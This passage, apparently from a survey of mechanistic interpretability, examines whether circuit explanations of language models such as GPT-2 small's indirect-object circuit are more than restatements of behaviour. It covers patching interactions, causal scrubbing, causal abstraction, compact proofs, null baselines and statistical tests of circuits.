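In the proof, the component corresponds to one head in those networks, and everything that bypasses it in the residual stream corresponds to the other. The interaction is again the noising effect minus the denoising effect, or how much the component's effect changes when the rest of the network is clean. Their paper calls the noising score the natural indirect effect and the denoising score the pure indirect effect, although some earlier work uses "natural indirect effect" for the denoising score.

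The interaction is 0 if the component or the rest has the same value in both runs, or if their effects on the output add. Otherwise, its size is at most the product of the change in the component, the change in the rest, and the greatest curvature of the later computation, meaning how sharply it departs from a straight line. Similar prompts therefore tend to produce small interactions.

The interaction can be large, as it is for head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, a name mover. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts in which the corrupted prompt had entirely new names and no repeated name. Copying this head's clean output into the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575 on average, while copying its corrupted output into the clean run lowered it by only 0.294. The interaction is 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281.

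| Head | Role | Denoising effect (rank of 144) | Noising effect (rank of 144) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | Name mover | +2.575 (1) | +0.294 (12) |
| Layer 8, head 6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.214 (1) |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.082 (2) |

The S-inhibition head shows the opposite pattern, ranking first by noising and 133rd by denoising. This is likely because its signal directs the name movers' attention to particular positions. In the corrupted run, the names at those positions are neither "Mary" nor "John", so a correct signal can't help the model choose between them.

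A head's denoising and noising scores are both correct, but neither is the head's own contribution. Denoising estimates what the head can supply when the rest of the network is processing another prompt, while noising estimates what the model loses when only this head has the wrong value. Ranking heads by noising therefore underrates those whose work others can cover, and ranking by denoising misses those that work only together with others.

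The choice of prompts affects how much the rankings differ. For GPT-2 small on this task, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the same names and 0.509 when it used new ones. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with new names fell to 0.15. Researchers also test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from known programs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these, and in 99 of them the interactions were essentially 0 throughout. Success on these networks may therefore be weak evidence of how a method performs on trained models.

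Scores for single components also may not add up to the score for a group. On a task in which GPT-2 small must name a year later than a given one, replacing the output of MLP 1 with an average lowered the score by 0.374, and doing the same to MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, which is more than the sum of 0.891. For any group, the full effect is the sum of the effects of noising each component alone, plus an interaction term for every pair, every triple and every larger subset. The published circuit for identifying indirect objects has 26 heads, so it has more than 67 million such interaction terms.

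Some of these terms are large. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched corrupted values into those 26 heads, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but when they patched all 144 heads in the model, it fell by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is corrupted.

A single head's interaction score can indicate such a dependence without identifying the components responsible. Four of the backup heads behave like name movers and have negative interactions, as expected if they could replace the name movers. Yet the noising effects of three of these heads hardly changed when Vaidvanathan and colleagues also corrupted the name movers. The noising effect of another backup head, whose interaction was only −0.07, rose from 0.05 to 0.31. This difference appeared only when the heads were patched together.

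## What a circuit explanation must add to a restatement of the input

In Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), a candidate doctor has to explain why opium puts people to sleep. He answers that it contains a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to cause sleep. This is true, but it only restates what he was asked to explain.

The philosopher of science Carl Craver uses the equations that Hodgkin and Huxley published in 1952 for the electrical impulse in a nerve cell to illustrate the difference between describing a phenomenon and describing its mechanism. The equations predict the shape of the impulse accurately, but they leave out how the cell membrane changes its permeability to sodium and potassium. Hodgkin and Huxley warned that the success of the equations was not evidence for the mechanism they had in mind. Biologists later traced the changes in permeability to proteins that form channels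 through the membrane.

Leavitt and Morcos made a similar complaint about interpretability research in 2020. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises their view that attention heatmaps and pictures of single components help researchers form intuitions but often don't lead to falsifiable claims. Leavitt and Morcos also warned against explanations that merely redescribe behaviour. Lee and colleagues think causal methods do better because researchers who use them more often state hypotheses that could fail.

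A refutable claim isn't necessarily an explanation, though. "The answer depends on the second name" is refutable, because changing the name might have had no effect, but it can't distinguish between two networks that respond the same way to every change of name. This suggests defining a restatement as an account of a network's behaviour on a task that is true of every network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.

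A mechanistic explanation is true of only some of the networks that produce the same outputs. To give one, a researcher has to name at least one intermediate variable, locate it in the network, and say how the network computes it and what later components do with it. A claim about location alone, such as "the answer depends on the final position after layer 8", is only a partial explanation. It would be false of some networks with the same outputs, but it identifies a position without specifying what the network does there.

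### What the indirect object circuit claims

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit in GPT-2 small and summarises it as a three-step procedure: find the names in the sentence, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. On its own, this procedure is a restatement, because every network that solves the task outputs the name that occurs once, even one that has memorised its answers.

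In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name is "John" and the answer is "Mary". The procedure of finding the repeated name and answering with the other one becomes an explanation when Wang and colleagues assign its steps to 26 attention heads of seven types and describe what information the heads pass to one another.

| Type of head | Number | Claimed job | Observation that could have gone the other way |
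|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" | On random tokens, these two heads attend to the preceding token more than any others |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", find the first one and record where it is | On random tokens, two of the three attend strongly to an earlier copy of the current token |
| Induction | 4 | Do the same job by using the mark from the previous token heads | On repeated random sequences, two of the four are among the five heads that behave most like this |
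| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry this information to the final position and steer the name movers away from "John" | Replacing what they send to the name movers shifts attention back to the first "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output | They copy over 95% of names, against under 20% for an average head |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to | They copy 98% of names with the sign reversed, against 12% for an average head |
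| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers fail | Disabling all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5% |

The evidence for the backup heads is weaker than the rest. Wang and colleagues discovered the compensation by accident, then selected the eight heads with the largest effects that belonged to no other group. The copying test is stronger because it doesn't use the task. For each name, they computed what a head would write if it attended only to that name, and checked whether the name was among the five tokens this output would favour most. A head that attends to "Mary" could have failed this test by writing something else.

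Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching. This method changes one head's direct input to another component and blocks the routes through other heads, so it tests a particular connection. They first looked for heads that directly affect the logits, then for heads that affect where the first group attends, and so on.

The recovery map for GPT-2 small did not show whether layers 7 and 8 move the name "John" to the final position or only information about its earlier occurrence. Wang and colleagues tested this by copying in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered prompts. Some altered prompts had unrelated names in the same places, which keeps the repeated name's position but changes its identity. Others swapped the first two names, which keeps the identity but reverses the position. The table gives the average logit difference in favour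 of the right name.

| Identity of the repeated name | Position intact | Position reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The results differ between the two columns and among the three rows, so the heads carry both the position and the name, but position matters more. Wang and colleagues approximate all six results with a sum of ±2.31 for the position and ±0.99 for the name (or 0 for an unrelated name), with a mean error of 7% of the original logit difference. When they lengthened the start of the sentence and kept the two occurrences of "John" the same distance apart, the logit difference hardly changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. The position signal therefore seems to be the distance between the two occurrences, not a place in the sentence.

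These claims are about an intermediate variable, and the model's answers alone could not have settled them, because a network that passed on only the name could have given the same answers to every ordinary prompt.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict how the model would behave on new prompts. If the model relies on detecting repetition, mentioning Mary a second time should cause more errors. They tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the usual prompts. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

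This result counts against the rival account that the model identifies the giver and then names the other person, since an extra mention of Mary should not matter to such a model. But the model still gave the right name the higher probability in more than three quarters of cases, so it can't only be removing repeated names. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit. The result supports the claim that the model uses repetition as a cue, but it is little evidence about which heads detect the repetition.

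Other parts of the account remain incomplete. With the rest of the attention heads replaced by averages, the circuit produces 87% of the model's logit difference. When Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, the two remained similar if the removed heads were a random selection or a whole type. But the worst selection they found in a search produced a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. They also leave the MLPs unexplained, although the model can no longer do the task when all MLPs after the first layer are disabled.

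Researchers still use the circuit as a reference point. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) looks for signs of the model's mistakes in its activations, and it chose the task partly because its findings could be compared with the known heads.

### Causal scrubbing

Wang and colleagues designed a separate experiment for nearly every claim in their account. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (2022), Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing, an attempt to derive the experiment from the hypothesis. They reasoned that a hypothesis about a network implies which activations one could exchange between prompts without changing the behaviour.

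1. Draw the hypothesis as a diagram of intermediate variables, and match each variable to a part of the network.
2. Replace the activations of each part with those from another randomly chosen prompt on which its variable has the same value. Repeat this for the variables that feed into it, with separately chosen prompts.
3. Replace every activation that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with one from an arbitrary prompt.
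4. Compare the network's average performance with its performance before the replacements.

If the hypothesis is right, the replacements should make no difference. The experiment with unrelated names tested one such replacement. If the S-inhibition heads carry only the position of the repeated name, their outputs should be interchangeable between any two prompts where that position is the same. But the replacement lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45, a loss of 31%, so that hypothesis fails. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a series of posts, applies the full procedure to a small language model that continues repeated sequences and to a model that checks whether brackets balance.

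The procedure can show that a hypothesis is false, but it can't penalise one for claiming too little. For example, the hypothesis that the whole model matters has a diagram with a single variable, the answer, which the entire network computes from the entire prompt. The diagram marks nothing as irrelevant and has no intermediate variable to exchange, so the procedure leaves every activation unchanged. Any network therefore gets a perfect score, and this result, like that of the embedding patch, has a likelihood ratio of 1 between any two mechanisms.

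The same problem arises for each variable in a more detailed diagram. Suppose a network adds three numbers by computing a + b and then adding c. The hypothesis "this network adds its three inputs" passes, but it would also pass if the network computed b + c first or looked the answer up in a table. All three methods give the same total on every input, so no exchange that depends only on the total can distinguish them.

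If a researcher specifies which two numbers the network adds first, causal scrubbing can show that the claim is false. With the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the hidden unit holds 1 + 2 = 3 and the network outputs 6. If the researcher wrongly claims that the unit holds b + c, causal scrubbing allows us to copy the unit's value from the inputs 4, 0 and 5, where b + c is also 5. The copied value is 4 + 0 = 4, the network adds the original 3, and the output is 7 instead of 6. Causal scrubbing can therefore distinguish procedures if the researcher has specified the steps on which they differ.

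The procedure also compares averages, so it can accept a hypothesis that is wrong even about how the model's outputs depend on its inputs. Suppose a model has to say whether the sum of two random whole numbers is odd, but its answer depends only on the first number. It will be right half the time. Someone proposes that it uses only the second number, so the procedure replaces the first number at random. The model is still right half the time, because the cases that improved cancel those that got worse, and the hypothesis gets a perfect score. Comparing the answers before and after replacement on each prompt would reveal the mistake. So would searching for the replacement that lowers performance most, since no replacement should lower it if the hypothesis is true.

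### Causal abstraction with unrestricted maps

Causal scrubbing tests whether a variable's value is all that matters about an activation. Researchers who use causal abstraction also test what happens when the variable takes a new value. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the answer as making the corresponding change in the network. Geiger (2025) uses causal abstraction as a common language for activation patching, causal scrubbing, circuit analysis and DAS.

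To make the corresponding change, a researcher needs a map that converts the network's activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variable. The researcher copies those coordinates from a donor run, converts the result back into an activation and lets the network finish. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of such patches after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. DAS allows only rotations, which preserve straight lines and distances.

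Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They proved that, under five assumptions, some reversible map gives a perfect match between any network and any algorithm for the same task:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so every layer retains all the information about the input.
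3. At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible answer.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

A small case shows how the proof works. Suppose a network has to report whether two bits differ, and a hidden layer has one distinct state for each of the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. We want to show that the layer contains the first bit as a separate variable. Let the map label each state with its two input bits. To change the first bit of 01, we use the map to convert the state into the label 01, change the label to 11, and look up the state for 11. The network then gives the right answer for 11.

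The patch succeeded because it restored the hidden state of another prompt, as critics claim in premise 2. It would have succeeded however the network had arranged its four states. In more complicated algorithms, changing a variable can produce a combination of values that matches no real input. The map can then assign that combination to any state that leads to the required answer, and at least one such state exists under the third assumption.

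The theorem's "any algorithm" covers only algorithms that give the same answers as the network on ordinary inputs. So with unrestricted maps, "this network implements algorithm A" is true whenever the network's answers agree with A's and the theorem's other assumptions hold. For all networks that meet those assumptions, the claim is a restatement in the sense defined above.

The theorem doesn't apply to networks that can't do the task, but Sutter and colleagues got high scores with some of these too. They tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on identifying the indirect object. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, whether the repeated name was the first or the second to appear. With a flexible map, they matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. The largest model began to solve the task only around training step 3,000, but the algorithm's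 match to it was nearly perfect from the start.

One reply is that the theorem describes an extreme form of overfitting, because building its map requires complete knowledge of the network and every input. Sutter and colleagues' results partly support this. Their maps worked on unseen test prompts but scored low when those prompts used an entirely new set of names. A map that had found the model's variable for sentence order should not have depended on which names were used. In another task, comparing pairs of vectors, their flexible map reached only about 50% for one algorithm. They attribute this to the map's limited capacity, so a perfect map may exist even if training cannot find it.

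Another reply is that most researchers use only linear maps, for which the theorem doesn't hold. In the largest Pythia model, the score with a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, as one would hope. But this reply depends on the model storing the variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes don't, such as a study that found the days of the week arranged in a circle. They admit they have no formal reason to trust the linear result more. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can supply part of the solution.

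A third reply is to reject the theorem's assumptions. A model with limited numerical precision might lose information about its input, and some models can't produce every possible output. Sutter and colleagues accept that such cases exist but expect the assumptions to hold well enough in practice. Their experiments on untrained models make this reply less important, because they found high scores even where the last assumption was false.

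The theorem implies that a perfect score is weak evidence until the researcher has specified which maps were allowed, tried the same maps on an untrained model, and tested them on names left out of the training. It doesn't show that published matches based on linear maps are uninformative.

### Compact proofs

Causal scrubbing can give a perfect score to a vague explanation, and causal abstraction can do the same if the map between explanation and model is elaborate enough. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead tested explanations by using them to prove that a model's accuracy is at least some level. Running the model on every input would also prove this, so an explanation is useful if it leads to a good guarantee with much less computation.

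Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, from different random starting points, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one layer, one attention head and no MLP. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and the models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

In their explanation of the models, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. On average, a number gets about 3.44 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1. For the input 40, 37, 20 and 5, the 40 therefore gets 3.44³ ≈ 41 times as much attention as the 37, and nearly 98% of the total. The hard cases are near-ties such as 40, 39, 39 and 39, where the 40 gets only 3.44 / (3.44 + 3), or 53%.

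The account of attention and copying adds to the restatement "the model outputs the largest number" because it could have been false of an equally accurate model. For example, Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on the order of the numbers, and accuracy stayed at 99.93%. They also found that copying becomes unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of inputs.

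They then used different amounts of this explanation in their proofs. Where a proof left part of the model unexplained, they had to assume that part behaves in the worst possible way.

| Proof | Number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Use the separate routes through the model | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also use the pattern of attention | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

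The last column counts the numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour. Without an explanation, they would need a table of 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs, or 2³⁰ entries.

The second proof relies on the model's output being a weighted average of what the head copies, plus a small direct contribution from the final number. Take the input 12, 40, 25, 7. If the model is right on 12, 40, 12, 7 and on 25, 40, 25, 7, and on the other simple combinations of this kind, it must also be right on the original input. The proof therefore needs to consider only inputs with at most three different numbers. There are 64³ = 262,144 triples of numbers, and each gives at most a few such inputs. The proof takes about four million times less computation than checking every input, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower.

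The third proof avoids checking every triple by using the finding that attention depends on the size of a number and hardly at all on the final number. This cuts the computation by another factor of 16 but lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points. The guarantee falls, even though the true accuracy is unchanged, because the model follows the simplified description only approximately and the proof must assume that every deviation does harm.

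The tightness of the guarantee also measures how closely the explanation fits the model. Among proofs of similar length, Gross and colleagues got tighter guarantees for models whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely. They could not shorten the part of the calculation that checks copying, and suggest this is partly because they don't understand how a model with 32 internal dimensions copies 64 different numbers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which assesses interpretability methods by standards from the philosophy of science, says compact proofs reward accuracy and simplicity directly, and reward precision through tighter bounds.

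Small errors can ruin a proof even when the explanation is nearly right. Gross and colleagues tried replacing each of the matrices behind the attention pattern with a simple approximation. Each error was small, but their worst-case combination was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. A low guarantee can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, or that it is right but nobody can show with little computation why the errors don't add up. Gross and colleagues suggest allowing arguments about typical errors instead of worst cases. They haven't tried their proof method on models with MLPs or on ordinary language, so the circuit in GPT-2 small has no such guarantee.

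### Four criteria and their conflicts

The studies above suggest four criteria for judging whether a circuit explanation goes beyond a restatement:

1. **Intermediate variables.** The researcher names quantities that the network computes on the way to its answer, and predicts what happens when someone changes them. The signal for the position of the repeated name meets this criterion.
2. **Compression.** The explanation is much shorter than a table of inputs and outputs, and someone can use it to derive the behaviour with less work than running every input.
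3. **Predictions on new inputs.** The explanation holds for prompts unlike those that the researcher used to find it, such as prompts with new names or a second mention of Mary.
4. **Exclusion of named rivals.** The researcher lists other mechanisms that would give the same answers and reports a result that counts against each of them.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which the last two criteria depend on each other. A model translates "the doctor" into Spanish with the masculine article "el", and one neuron causes this choice. In the training data, every doctor is male and every male person is a doctor. The neuron could represent "doctor", which would make the translation biased, or "male", which would not. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations using prompts that resemble the training data, but they can with a prompt about a man who isn't a doctor. They will think of trying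 that prompt only after naming the alternative explanation.

Meeting one criterion can make it harder to meet another. Gross and colleagues' shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees because they simplified the model in ways that departed from its real computation. Wang and colleagues faced the same choice with the backup heads. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads reproduced the model's normal performance about as well as the full circuit, but its behaviour diverged from the model's more easily when they removed further heads. The smaller circuit is therefore a better summary of the model's ordinary behaviour but a worse account of what the network contains.

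Good predictions don't establish intermediate variables, since the models that Karvonen and colleagues trained to predict the effects of prompt edits did so without access to any internals. A correct account of a mechanism may also fail to predict behaviour on new prompts, because other components become active there. On the prompts that mention Mary twice, the S-inhibition heads also attended to her second mention, which Wang and colleagues had not seen on ordinary prompts and could not explain. Their account of the usual prompts may still be right. A compact proof gives a guarantee for every input in a fixed set, but none for inputs outside it.

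The hardest conflict is between compressing an explanation and ruling out its rivals. A hypothesis with few variables is short, but many mechanisms will fit it. Each added detail rules out some of them and adds another way the hypothesis could fail a test. Even a detailed hypothesis may not be the only one that fits, since several circuits can pass the same test. When two hypotheses both pass, the more detailed one is usually better to publish, because readers can shorten it themselves but can't recover the missing steps from a summary.

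## Tests that a circuit claim could fail

Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm perfectly to networks that had never learned the task. A method that can do this may return an explanation where there is nothing to explain, and researchers can't tell from the score alone. They can check with a null baseline, which means running the same method on something that can't contain the mechanism and comparing the scores.

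### Dead salmon and untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon with MRI while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose signal seemed to predict what the photographs showed. The analysis tested thousands of small volumes without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. Irrelevant attention heads can pass a large patching sweep in the same way.

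*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar findings about neural networks. Researchers have used probes, circuit discovery, causal abstraction and other methods to obtain plausible explanations from randomly initialised networks.

In one of the paper's experiments, researchers trained a probe to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, an older language model. The probe did far better than guessing at every layer. But when they trained the same probe on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, no layer of the real model did significantly better than the copies. A network with random weights still gives "terrible" a different vector from "wonderful", and a probe can use that difference.

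The trained model sometimes does better in this comparison. A probe identified parts of speech better from BERT's middle layers than from the random copies. In another experiment, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m. The word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, which fell to about 38% after they had passed through layers with random weights. The trained layers raised it slightly above the level of the embeddings, and by the end of the network they were clearly ahead of the random ones. So the model's layers do add something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

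*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a test that works for any method with a score:

1. Run the method on the trained network and record the score.
2. Build B null networks, for example by giving the same architecture random weights.
3. Run the whole method on each of them, including any search for the best site.
4. Calculate p = (1 + number of null networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

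With 20 null networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.01. If we apply the test to the embedding patch, all 20 random networks have a recovery of 1, so p is 21/21 = 1. The test therefore detects a guaranteed result even if nobody has traced the connections. For other patches, recovery may be erratic in a random network because the gap between the two unpatched runs can be close to zero. A partly trained version of the model may then be a better baseline.

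The parts of a null network that are randomised determine what the comparison measures. In the experiment on places, the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised everything after them, so the comparison measured only what the layers add. Randomising a single layer would measure what that layer adds. For a claim about location, a closer baseline is the same edit at random sites, as in Wang and Veitch's study of truthfulness.

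*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes beating a random network as a low bar. Beating this baseline is evidence that training put something there, but not that the researcher has described it correctly. For example, a head that carries the repeated name and one that carries its position could both beat the baseline easily.

### Testing a circuit as a whole

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned three common expectations about circuits into statistical tests. They treated a circuit as a set of connections between components, and ran it by supplying replacement values for connections left out of the circuit.

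- Equivalence: the circuit should do the task as well as the full model. On each prompt, one of the two may score higher. If the circuit is equivalent, each should win about half the time, and the circuit fails if the split is too uneven.
- Independence: the circuit should contain everything relevant to the task. The researcher removes it and runs the rest of the model. The circuit fails if the scores of what remains are still statistically related to the full model's scores.
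- Minimality: the circuit should have no unnecessary connections. To measure what an unnecessary connection looks like, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new connections and record the change. The circuit fails if removing one of its own connections matters no more than that.

The minimality test corrects for the number of connections. With 1,000 connections and an overall error rate of 5%, a researcher could call a connection unnecessary only if its p-value were below 0.00005.

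Shi and colleagues applied the tests to two circuits built into networks by design and four that researchers had found in trained transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Completing Python documentation | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Identifying the indirect object | Failed | Failed | Failed |
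| Naming a later year | Failed | Failed | Failed |

A circuit that fails may still have value. Shi and colleagues found that the circuits from trained models were far from random. They offer a weaker test that requires a circuit only to be more faithful than most random ones. They also found that two of the circuits approximated the model almost as well after losing 20% of their connections.

A circuit can also pass the equivalence and independence tests just because the sample is too small to reveal a problem. Suppose the full model beats the circuit on 70% of all prompts. A standard two-sided test at the 5% level would miss this about 85% of the time with 10 prompts, but only about 2% of the time with 100. In Mayo's terms, the same test is much more severe with the larger sample.

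The equivalence test also ignores the size of the difference between the circuit's score and the model's. A circuit that scores slightly better than the model on half the prompts and much worse on the other half would pass. Researchers should therefore also report the average per-prompt difference.

### When several circuits pass

Passing a test is stronger evidence for a circuit if other circuits would fail it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example in which three circuits pass, using an OR network like the one discussed earlier. Components A and B both copy the input X, which is 0 or 1, so the output always equals X.

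To test a circuit, we set every component outside it to 0. A alone, B alone, and the two together each give the right output for both inputs, so all three circuits are perfectly faithful. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because it leaves A and B tied and rejects the circuit that contains both, even though the network uses both.

Ordinary patching can settle the question. If we run the network with X = 0 and copy in the value of A from a run with X = 1, the network outputs 1. The circuit with only B predicts 0, because A is not part of it. Patching B rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both components. We knew in advance which patches would separate these candidates, but finding such patches in a large network is difficult.

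*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, investigated how common such ties are. The researchers trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could check every candidate explanation. They tested both of the usual strategies: finding a circuit and then interpreting it, or choosing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network. Neither strategy gave a unique answer in any case. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

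One circuit can have several interpretations. Suppose a circuit computes whether two bits differ. One hidden unit is on if at least one bit is 1, and another is on if both are. The output is on when the "at least one" unit is on and the "both" unit is off. We could also say that the output is on when the two hidden units differ. These descriptions disagree only when "both" is on and "at least one" is off, which no input can produce. If a circuit had ten units, each with one input combination that never occurs, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 descriptions would fit its ordinary behaviour.

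A researcher could rule out one description by forcing the hidden units into the unused combination and seeing what the network does, but this would test a state that never occurs in normal use. Someone who wants to know how the network handles real inputs could reasonably treat the two descriptions as equivalent. The tie between A and B matters more, because the circuits imply different outcomes if A failed.

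Researchers can't repeat the exhaustive search on a language model. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections when researchers count the inputs to each attention head separately, and the number of possible subsets has more than 9,700 digits. It is unclear whether ties become more or less common in larger models. A language model must give sensible answers to far more inputs, and each input rules out some explanations, but the model also has far more components that could form alternatives.

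### How often a claim changes with the settings

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much a circuit claim depends on choices that a competent analyst could defend. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to file technical documentation for high-risk systems. Mahale argues that a circuit would be useful in such a filing only if a second analyst with the same model and tool reached a compatible conclusion.

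The study used GPT-2 small and the indirect object identification task. It varied seven choices, including the search method, replacement values, evaluation metric and sample of prompts, and took every option from a published implementation. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of its location (early, middle or late layers) and size. Mahale registered the analysis plan before the main run.

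Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of combinations, described a large circuit in the early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, described a small circuit in the late layers. These two statements contradict each other about where the model does the task.

| Statements compared | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| Layers and size | 73.2% |
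| Layers and size, with the same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Layers only, for circuits of the same size | 27.1% |
| Layers only, for random circuits of the same size | 38.2% |

Much of the disagreement therefore comes from circuit size. With size held fixed, the circuits agree more than random ones do, so they contain some information about the model. But more than a quarter of the pairs still disagree about the layers. Using the same sample of prompts reduced the overall disagreement by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so a researcher who only repeats an analysis on a new sample could miss nearly all of this variation.

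One objection is that the circuits may differ in structure but implement the same mechanism. Mahale cites a study by Bayat Makou and colleagues in which circuits with different structures carried out the same computation. If all the circuits in the new study were equivalent in this way, their differences would show only which one each analysis happened to pick.

Mahale answers this by checking whether the circuits are right on the same prompts. Two circuits agreed on about 60% of prompts, but that is close to what their accuracies alone would produce. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015, much lower than it should be for interchangeable circuits.

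This is good evidence against the claim that all the circuits are equivalent, but the ones that do the task well might still be equivalent. A third of the circuits have only ten connections, the smallest size, and circuits of that size were right about half the time, no better than choosing between two names at random. Two circuits that choose at random will be right on unrelated sets of prompts, whatever mechanism the model uses. Most analysts would reject such circuits because they don't do the task.

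Leaving out the smallest circuits doesn't remove the problem. Among circuits with 2,000 connections, 57% of pairs gave different statements, while random circuits of that size all gave the same one. Only at 5,000 connections or more did the circuits all give the same statement, and random circuits of those sizes did too. The study covers one model and one task, and a planned replication on Pythia-160m had not yet been run when Mahale published it.

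### Whether the score prefers the better circuit

Circuit searches usually select for faithfulness. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a higher faithfulness score identifies the better of two circuits of the same size. They measured faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the full model's. They then judged each circuit on 100 new prompts, usually by how often it gave the same answer as the full model. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts.

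They used four tasks in pretrained language models and ten from InterpBench, a set of small transformers whose mechanisms are known because researchers built them in. The table gives the share of misranked pairs among circuits found by four automatic search methods.

| Values supplied outside the circuit | Pretrained models | Known mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from another prompt | 18.0% | 8.7% |
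| Average activations | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Zeros | 41.2% | 28.9% |

Choosing at random would misrank about half of the pairs that differ, so the score helps little in pretrained models when activations are replaced with zeros. When they are replaced with activations from another prompt, errors are less common and usually small. In pretrained models, the misranked circuit matched about one to two percentage points fewer answers on average, depending on the search method.

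The true circuit is known in each of the ten InterpBench tasks, so Geng and colleagues could compare it directly with altered versions in which they had swapped some components for others. In one task, when they supplied zeros, the score ranked the altered circuit above the true one in 71.7% of comparisons. In those cases, the altered circuits matched 61 points fewer answers on average than the true one. When they supplied activations from other prompts instead, this happened in only 1.1% of comparisons, and the altered circuits matched almost as many answers as the true one.

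Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the replacement values. The components inside a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the model, and replacing those signals changes the conditions the circuit works in. A circuit can then score well because it happens to tolerate the replacements. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the model's normal signals outside the circuits. In 96 cases they found a restoration that corrected the ranking and also worked on new prompts. They made up to 50 attempts per pair, so the strength of this evidence depends on how easily the same search could reverse a correct ranking.

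A circuit can also match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism. In another InterpBench task, the true circuit matched 97.8% of the answers, while the circuits from one search method matched all of them and so were better by the behavioural standard. The study is therefore good evidence that selecting by faithfulness can favour a circuit that behaves less like the model, but it does not provide a score that reliably selects the true mechanism.

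### Thresholds fixed in advance

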